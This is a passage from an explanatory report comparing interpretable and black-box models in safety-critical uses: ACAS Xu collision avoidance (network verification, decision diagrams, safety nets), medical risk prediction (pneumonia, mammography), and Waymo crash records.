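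Reluplex rounds numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its proofs are certain to be correct.

A bigger limitation is that the properties require little. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) points out that many of them rule out certain advisories without determining the right one. According to the paper, one of the head-on properties applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or faster. The two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The strongest turn would move the drone only about 25 feet sideways in that time, so the advisory would make almost no difference. The proof rules out one gross error but doesn't show that the network avoids collisions.

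Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks the network's output against the stated properties and reorders the scores if they violate one. The layer takes less than a millisecond and guarantees the stated properties, which the original network may violate, but it can't guarantee any others.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

In flight, the network gives an advisory every second, the aircraft moves, and the network responds to the new position. A series of advisories that each look reasonable can still end in a collision, so Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

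They started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other, and worked backward one second at a time to find which earlier positions and advisories could have led there. If they reached a point where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, they had found an encounter that started safely and ended in a near collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. They then replayed any such encounter on the original networks.

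The search usually found a near collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow drone, which began turning as soon as the intruder came within range but couldn't get clear. In another, the intruder came from behind while the drone was already moving away from its path, and the network turned the drone back into it. In a third, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, when the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but as inputs to the network they are at opposite ends of the scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* suggests that networks for a similar system could use the sine and cosine of the angle instead, which removes the jump.

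Bak and Tran proved that the system was safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds its inputs to the grid. They found a near collision at 964 feet per second when the system used the original networks.

Random testing would have found few of these cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, so a developer who ran 1.5 million of them would probably have seen no near collisions.

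However, Bak and Tran didn't report what the original table would have done in the same encounters. Their study therefore shows that the networks are unsafe in some encounters, but not that compressing the table made them unsafe. A slow drone may be unable to escape a much faster intruder whatever logic it uses. The turn back into the intruder's path looks more like a fault in the networks, but the table might contain the same fault.

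### How an average can hide errors

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with the tables in the industry standard of December 2020. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of the states where the table's advisory is a turn.

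An overall average can hide this difference because most states need no turn. Suppose that 95 percent of states are "clear of conflict" and 5 percent need a turn. One of the five networks agreed with the table in 98.2 percent of the first group and 59.9 percent of the second, so its average would be

0.95 × 98.2% + 0.05 × 59.9% = 96.3%

This network is 96 percent accurate overall, but it gives the wrong advisory in two out of five states that need a turn. The correct advisory is "clear of conflict" in 95 percent of states, so a program that always gave that answer would be 95 percent accurate but would never prevent a collision.

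The figures of 57 to 70 percent are probably unfair to the networks, though, because the networks seem to have learned from an older table. Julian and colleagues compressed a table with 120 million states in all, while the 2020 standard has five tables with about 90 million states each. The networks also cover nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, while the newer tables have ten. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the tables, although Boniol and colleagues treat all of it as a weakness of neural networks. A fair test would use new networks trained on the 2020 tables.

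Julian and colleagues' own results show a milder form of the same pattern on a matching table. Their single large network differed from the table in 2 percent of all states, but in 6 to 10 percent of the states where the table's instruction was to turn.

An advisory that differs from the table's isn't always dangerous. In many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, and a weak left turn may work about as well as a strong one. This would explain how the final networks could match the table's collision rate in simulation while often giving different advisories. An authority would need to know which differences lead to a collision, and neither the average nor the breakdown by type of state shows that.

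### An exact replacement for the table

Boniol and colleagues' alternative is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure that computer scientists have used since the 1980s to check circuit designs. It reaches an answer through yes-or-no questions, as a decision tree does, but it stores identical parts only once and skips questions that can't affect the answer.

Suppose a drone should turn if the intruder is near (y) and is either ahead (x) or getting closer (z). As a formula, this is the example that Boniol and colleagues use:

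f = (x and y) or (y and z)

A full table needs eight rows, and a full decision tree has seven questions. A BDD that asks about y first needs only three:

1. Is the intruder near? If not, don't turn.
2. Is it ahead? If so, turn.
3. Is it getting closer? If so, turn. Otherwise, don't.

The number of tests a diagram needs depends on the order of the variables. A diagram that tests x, then y, then z needs four tests, because it has to test y separately in each branch.

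For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each quantity and wrote the numbers in binary, which takes 30 bits per state. Each bit becomes a yes-or-no question in the diagram. They chose a binary code in which neighboring values differ by one bit, so neighboring states, which usually have the same advisory, share more of the diagram. For one of the five tables, reordering the questions cut the diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables for every state on the grid, and Boniol and colleagues checked the final program against every table entry.

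| | Original tables | Networks | BDDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for each previous advisory | 944 MB | About 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
| Average time on a desktop computer | 123 microseconds | 1.6 microseconds | 0.45 microseconds |
| Average time on four small onboard computers | Too large to load | 72 to 514 microseconds | 3 to 7 microseconds |
| Same advisory as the table | Yes | Not always | Yes, at every grid point |

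All five diagrams together take about 12 MB, a tenth of the limit for older avionics. Comparing this with the original tables' 944 MB overstates the saving, because those tables store scores for all five advisories and the diagrams store only the best advisory. A fairer comparison is with a table that also stores only the best advisory, which would take about 90 MB at one byte per state.

The missing scores are also the main weakness of the diagrams. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before it chooses an advisory, and Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't do this. To handle uncertain sensor readings, the system that Julian and colleagues describe picks the advisory with the best weighted score over several possible intruder positions. The diagrams would need an addition to do that too, even with a single intruder. Boniol and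 colleagues estimate that including the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams considerably larger.

The speed advantage matters little for a single lookup, because ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second and even 514 microseconds is fast enough. Speed matters most when the system has to make hundreds of evaluations for up to 30 intruders, which the diagrams can't handle yet.

### When the table itself breaks a rule

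A BDD makes properties easy to check. The engineer builds one diagram for the states that the property covers and another for the advisories it allows, then combines them with the system's diagram to find any forbidden cases and the exact states in which they occur. A property can also compare two inputs directly. For example, Boniol and colleagues confirmed that all five tables give "clear of conflict" whenever a slower intruder is behind the drone.

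They also checked the ten properties from Reluplex. Six held in every table they apply to, and the other four failed in at least one. For example, the networks were supposed to order a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved that one network does this, but the property fails in the tables for drones that are already turning right. The property about weak left turns, which a network had violated, does hold in the table.

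Some of these comparisons are inexact. Two of the original properties concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues can't have tested them in the same form. Katz and colleagues also proved several properties for only one of the 45 networks. Still, the counterexamples are real entries in the standard's tables.

When a table and a property conflict, either could be wrong. The table gives the best action under its model of how aircraft move, but the model may be mistaken. The property expresses what an engineer expects, and the engineer may not have considered that reversing a turn can be worse than continuing it. An exact copy of the table preserves its faults, but it lets engineers find each conflict and decide what to do about it.

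### Storing the network's mistakes

A third option, called a safety net, keeps the network and adds a list of its mistakes. Mathieu Damour and colleagues applied it to a reduced version of ACAS Xu in 2021. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, they divided the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one. Where they couldn't prove agreement, they stored the table's answer. In flight, the system checks the stored list first and runs the network only if it finds nothing.

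*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, simplifies the method. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point and stored every wrong answer. They used two open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
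| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

(One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.)

The certification argument is based on the table being the complete specification. EASA wants evidence of how well a model will perform on inputs it hasn't seen, but statistical estimates of this are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. With a safety net, the developers test the network at every grid point and correct every error, so the system's error rate on the grid is exactly zero. A worse network needs more corrections but doesn't make the system less accurate. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone explaining the network.

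The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds values between them to the nearest point, and the safety of that rounding still has to be shown. The 2021 version was stronger in this respect because it proved agreement across whole boxes.

The system may not need a network at all, because a plain list of advisories would take less memory. The version for turns has about 2.15 million states, so a list with one byte per state would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For climbs and descents, a list of 36.5 million states would take 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage could reduce the larger system to about 20 MiB, but the list could also shrink to 17 MiB by using half a byte per state. They compare their systems with a 4 GiB table that holds far more states and a score for every advisory, which makes the saving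 look much larger than it is.

The safety net might do better on full-size tables, but nobody has shown this with the simplified method. The diagrams from Boniol and colleagues already work on the tables in the standard. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a safety net for one of those tables would need at least 65 MB, compared with less than 3 MB for a diagram.

### Does this carry over to camera images?

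For encounters with a single intruder, ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the premise that restricting models must lower performance. A rule against neural networks would not have lowered performance at the grid points, since binary decision diagrams (BDDs) match the tables exactly and fit in the available memory. The poor result from decision trees in 2018, which had seemed to support the premise, came from the way the trees stored the table and not from a general weakness of yes-or-no questions, since BDDs are closely related to decision trees.

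The case supports interpretable models in the strict sense less strongly. An engineer can follow any single decision through at most 30 questions for each advisory, but the whole program has about 1.5 million lines of generated code, and nobody could read it from start to finish. Engineers can trust it because they compared it with a full specification, and they could make that comparison equally well for a network with a safety net.

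A runway detector has no full specification. The 30 bits that describe an ACAS Xu state allow about a billion combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Even a 32-by-32-pixel black-and-white picture takes 1,024 bits, and a camera image takes far more. Even with unlimited computing power, no calculation would give the right answer for each image the way dynamic programming does for each encounter. People have to label the images, and they can label only a sample.

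An ACAS Xu network therefore has a different job from a runway network. It memorizes a known list, and in the safety-net study it was deliberately trained and tested on the same complete data. A runway network is useful only if it works on images that nobody has labeled. A safety net can't store corrections for those images because nobody knows which ones the network will get wrong.

Formal proof has a similar problem. An engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles, but there is no such formula for "the image shows a runway". She can instead prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues did this for individual ACAS Xu states. At one state, a network's advisory could change when the inputs shifted by 0.05 on their normalized scale, but not when they shifted by 0.025. A proof like this for a runway image would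 show that slight noise doesn't move the detected corners, but not that the corners were in the right place or that the network would still find them in fog.

No one has yet found an exact, checkable form for the detector, but exact methods could still cover the rest of a landing system. Once the detector has produced four corners, the remaining inputs are a short list of numbers, and engineers can specify what the pose estimator and the health monitor should do with them. Requiring exact, checkable components for those parts would probably reduce performance only slightly.

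## Medical prediction: interpretable models compared with black boxes

Predicting which patients will die or develop cancer is more like finding a runway than avoiding a collision, because developers have only a sample of past cases. Researchers have tested interpretable models and black boxes on the same patient records and scans, so their performance can be compared directly. A large randomized trial has also measured what happens to patients when a screening program uses a black box.

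### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which are tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She argues that when analysts prepare such a table well, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models, such as neural networks, and simple ones, such as short lists of rules.

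One example is her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

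1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. The three rules and COMPAS have similar error rates on the county's data. CORELS finds such lists by minimizing

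share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS rather than producing it with machine learning. Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and one from her own group won a prize.

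Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because a perfect one could replace the black box, as Delseny and colleagues also noted. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about it 10 percent of the time, and users can't tell when. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's output may work differently. In American arrest data, for example, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an explanation that refers to race could predict the output of a model that never uses race.

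Her case is weaker for images. She accepts that neural networks have brought major gains there and that interpretability is harder to define. Her main example is a network that compares parts of a photograph, such as the head of a sparrow, with parts of its training images and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks her colleagues started from. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network still calculates each similarity from numbers that nobody can interpret.

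### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin expects to find accurate simple models in many fields because of the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as every model whose error on the training data is below a threshold. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model, the condition is

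L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the developer is willing to accept. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

Suppose a program can choose from a million models, of which 1,000 are short enough to read. The best model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and ε is one percentage point, so the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of up to 11 percent. Say there are 2,000 of these, which makes the ratio 0.2 percent. If the readable models were a random sample of the million, the chance that at least one of them was in the set would be

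1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If only 20 models were in the set, the chance would be about 2 percent.

Readable models aren't a random sample, because they are all simple and may all fail for the same reason. The example shows why a large Rashomon set makes an accurate readable model more likely, but a large set doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The size of the set also depends on ε. A court might accept a model that is one percentage point less accurate, but Durand and colleagues' runway detector is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 approaches. A model that fails one percentage point more often would fail at least 100 times as often as allowed. The developer would have to set ε to about a hundredth of a percentage point, which could shrink the set from 2,000 models to 20.

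*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recommends an easy check before developers search for a readable model. They run several standard methods on the same data, and if very different methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large.

Semenova and colleagues found that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the models under consideration perform well. In noisy data, cases that look the same can have different outcomes, as when two pneumonia patients have identical test results but one dies and the other recovers. Complicated models then tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts choose a simpler type of model, and a larger share of the simpler models perform well. Runway images have much less of this noise, because a person can nearly always mark the runway in a clear image. Complicated models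 may therefore keep their advantage on runway images even if they have none in predicting deaths.

### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a patient's characteristics with a fixed weight for each. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they couldn't tell what the networks had learned.

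Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to another set of records from the project. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died, and describes each with 46 characteristics. They used a generalized additive model, which has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points added or subtracted for one characteristic, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics. A formula then converts the total into a probability:

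probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A starting value of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of death of about 10 percent. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else adds or subtracts points, the total is about −0.85 and the probability is about 30 percent. A doctor can check each step by looking at the curves.

Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set of records, used to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

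| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (trees that correct earlier ones) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions scored highest on the pneumonia task and practically tied with boosted trees at predicting hospital readmission. Choosing this interpretable model did not measurably reduce predictive performance on either task.

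This comparison leaves out neural networks, however. Caruana and colleagues report that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they would score about 0.86, the same as the additive model. On the other pneumonia records, the networks beat logistic regression by 0.09, but Caruana and colleagues don't report an additive model for those. The 1990s researchers may have given up a good deal of accuracy for readability because more accurate readable models did not exist yet.

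The pneumonia model has only 56 curves and pairs, so a doctor could look through all of them. The hospital readmission model has 4,456, too many for anyone to review, but a doctor can still see which ones raised a particular patient's predicted risk.

### How the curves exposed a false lesson about asthma

The pneumonia model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. In the records, they did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the model was meant for deciding who needs a hospital bed, and if it rated asthmatics as low risk, hospitals might send them home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

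A program that learned written rules had revealed the same pattern in the 1990s, so the researchers distrusted their neural networks. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar mistakes they hadn't found.

The additive model later showed they were right to worry, since it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, adds heart disease. Caruana believes the old networks had learned these patterns too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one model can therefore reveal problems in another model trained on the same data, but it won't show everything the other has learned.

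The strange shape of the heart rate curve also led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, where they found no recorded values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Ordinary testing on the same records could not have caught the asthma problem. Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. All the asthmatics in the test records received intensive care, so a model that predicts 5 percent looks accurate, and correcting it to predict 20 percent would lower its test score. Records from another hospital wouldn't help if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. Researchers would have to send asthmatics home to measure their risk without intensive care, and Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting such data would be unethical.

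A different kind of black-box test could have caught the asthma error. Researchers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in each test patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 characteristics, they could have repeated this for each one and shown the results to a doctor. The additive model has the advantage of already showing this information in its curves, so nobody has to suspect asthma first. For a model that uses camera images, changing one pixel at a time would reveal very little.

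Finding the mistake also doesn't show what the right value is. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. How much it should raise the risk is a matter of judgment, because the records contain almost no asthmatics who went without treatment.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under normal care. The model becomes dangerous only when doctors use it to decide on treatment. Runway images used for testing could have a similar problem. If they come from flights with human pilots, who tend to avoid landing in the worst visibility, they will include few of the low-visibility approaches that an autonomous aircraft might attempt.

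### Mirai and a simpler version of it

Mirai is a neural network that uses mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. A convolutional network turns each image into a set of features, and a transformer then combines them into a risk score.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, tested what Mirai relied on by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for patients with visible abnormalities. This input-output test showed that Mirai depends heavily on differences between the two breasts.

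They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around those differences. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a short calculation:

1. Subtract the features of one breast from those of the other at each location.
2. Find the region with the largest difference in each of the two standard views.
3. Average the two largest differences to get the risk score.

A radiologist can see which region produced AsymMirai's score. The model is only partly interpretable, though, because its features still come from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

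The study drew on 210,067 screening exams from 81,824 patients of Emory University's hospitals in Georgia. The comparison with Mirai used 16,314 of these patients, and fewer of them had enough follow-up for the longer periods.

| Period | Patients | Mirai, AUROC | AsymMirai, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
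| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Mirai was significantly better over every period when the two models were compared directly. If the models were equally good, the chance of seeing a gap this large would be 0.2 percent for one year and below 0.1 percent for the other periods. Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but the direct comparison is the right test because both models scored the same patients.

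The loss is larger than a gap of 0.05 suggests. Guessing scores 0.5, so over five years Mirai is 0.21 better than guessing and AsymMirai, the simpler model, is 0.16 better, about a quarter less. AsymMirai also had the advantage of training on Emory patients, whereas Mirai was tested on Emory's data without having trained on any of it.

The gap between the two models varied by patient group. For African American patients, the one-year AUROC was 0.82 with Mirai and 0.73 with AsymMirai. For women under 50, the models did not differ significantly over any period.

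AsymMirai's readable step did have practical uses. It showed that some false alarms came from a badly positioned breast or an implant missing from one image. When the model picked out nearly the same region in successive exams, its three-year AUROC rose to 0.92, but that figure comes from only 183 patients, and very few of them developed cancer.

A model's measured score means little unless the test cases match the conditions of use. An earlier test of Mirai at Emory gave a five-year AUROC of 0.76, but it included diagnostic exams, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed those exams, Mirai's AUROC fell to 0.71, a drop as large as the gap between the two models.

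Rudin is one of the study's senior researchers, so the interpretable model wasn't a weak one that critics built to beat. The study supports Durand and colleagues' premise that restricting models can lower performance on images, even when the simpler model keeps most of the original network. A different interpretable design might do better.

### A randomized trial of an opaque model

A model with a better AUROC doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested the effect of a black box, Transpara, on actual screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group,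 Transpara first rated each exam's risk. One radiologist then read the exams rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. Transpara also helped the radiologists with detection.

The first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a later analysis in which the software increased cancer detection by 29 percent without increasing false positives, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

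Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

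| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial shows that the software was not much worse than a second radiologist on interval cancers, and it may have been better. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with the software, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the trial doesn't establish the 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if the interval ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did.

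The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Judging by the figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial has not yet shown whether the software saves lives.

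MASAI is still good evidence that an opaque model can be useful and that researchers can establish this without explaining how the model works. The result applies to the software and the radiologists together, much as Durand and colleagues want authorities to judge a runway detector as part of a whole system. The trial had no group with interpretable software, so it can't show whether the model had to be opaque to get these results.

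The trial also shows that measuring rare failures takes a lot of testing. About 53,000 women in each group were too few to establish whether the software reduced an event that affects fewer than two women in 1,000, and the runway detector's failures have to be much rarer than that.

### Does validation matter more than explanation?

Some medical ethicists argue that critics hold black boxes to a standard that medicine itself rarely meets. Doctors trust some drugs they can't explain because they have seen them work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood.

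Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, and only clinical trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, doctors should choose the model that performs best in careful tests, because more patients die when doctors choose a less accurate model for its simplicity.

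Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how explanation methods can fail when a doctor must make a decision about an individual patient. They therefore recommend thorough validation on data from the place where developers built the model and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability.

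Like Rudin, they distrust post-hoc explanations, but they want better testing, while she wants models that need no separate explanation. Where a readable model is just as accurate, as on Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia records, a hospital can use the readable model and also test it better.

The asthma case is the hardest for people who rely on validation. They can reply that the model was accurate for the question it was trained on, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question without testing it there. This is true, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ, and in this case people noticed because they read a rule.

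Other ethicists reply that a prediction helps a patient only through what the doctor does with it. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80 percent of cases, a black box in 90 percent and a readable model in 87 percent. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 85 percent of the time. If they trust the readable model enough to follow it in 80 percent of cases, they will be right 85.6 percent of the time, even though the model is less accurate. The MASAI trial accounted for this by measuring results after radiologists had used the software.

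Neither argument applies directly to aircraft. The comparison with aspirin depends on how little doctors know about the causes of disease, and the ethicists who make it contrast medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why a bridge will hold. Engineers can explain much of an aircraft in the same way, but nobody has a theory of how the runway detector recognizes runways, so it is more like aspirin. The argument about doctors' trust matters for advice to pilots, but Xwing's detector sends its output to other software, which uses or rejects it by fixed rules.

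### Recent evidence and the missing aviation test

Recent reviews of medical AI add few direct comparisons. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes transparent models as typically limited on complex images. This is a general judgment, like that of Delseny and colleagues, and is not based on new measurements.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* compares studies that included some form of explanation with studies that did not, using a score for how closely the model's outline of a tumor matches the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The averages were 0.916 with explanations and 0.891 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison can't show whether an interpretable model would be less accurate, because the studies came from different teams and most of those with explanations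 used heat maps, which don't restrict the model.

*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* warns that language models can give fluent reasons for an answer that don't match the computation behind it. A doctor who asks why a model recommended a dose of insulin may find its written explanation more convincing than a heat map, even though it may be no more reliable.

The medical results suggest that interpretable models lose little or no predictive performance compared with black boxes on tables with meaningful columns, and somewhat more on images. A runway detector also works on images, but it looks for something that is either in the picture or not, whereas Mirai predicts who will develop cancer, which even the best model can do only in part. A loss of 0.05 in AUROC on mammograms therefore can't be converted into a number of missed runways.

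A direct test would be to train an interpretable detector and a neural network on the same runway images and compare their failure rates. Neither Durand and colleagues nor Valentin and colleagues did this. The drone collision-avoidance studies compared different types of model on the same aviation data, but those studies started from a complete table of answers.

Rudin has proposed a rule that would make developers run such tests. Companies that introduce a black box for important decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Xwing, for example, would have had to build an interpretable runway detector and publish its failure rate alongside the network's. Rudin also considers a stricter version, which would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Durand and colleagues' objection to an interpretable-only policy wouldn't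 apply to either version, because a developer could still use a neural network that performed better.

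## Driverless cars: safety shown by crash records

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance for researchers to compare their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities. Nobody has assigned journeys at random to computers and human drivers, the way women were assigned to two groups in the MASAI trial to measure the effect of a black box. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the most established operator in the United States. Its cars use neural networks to recognize objects and predict how they will move, so their record shows how safe a system with unreadable parts can be in service.

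### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It takes its crash counts from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police records.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
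|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from the numbers of Waymo crashes, with the human benchmark taken as exact. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, a number inferred from Waymo's figures. Human drivers would have had about 58.

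The most recent peer-reviewed paper behind these figures is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025). It covers the first 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent below the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

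### Adjusting for place and road type

Crash rates differ greatly from place to place. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, and it also varies within each city. Waymo therefore calculates

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If driverless taxis do 70 percent of their driving downtown, the human benchmark adjusted to that mix is 4.8. A fleet with one crash per million miles would then be 79 percent below the benchmark instead of 64 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can change the result substantially.

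The benchmark also leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't account for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

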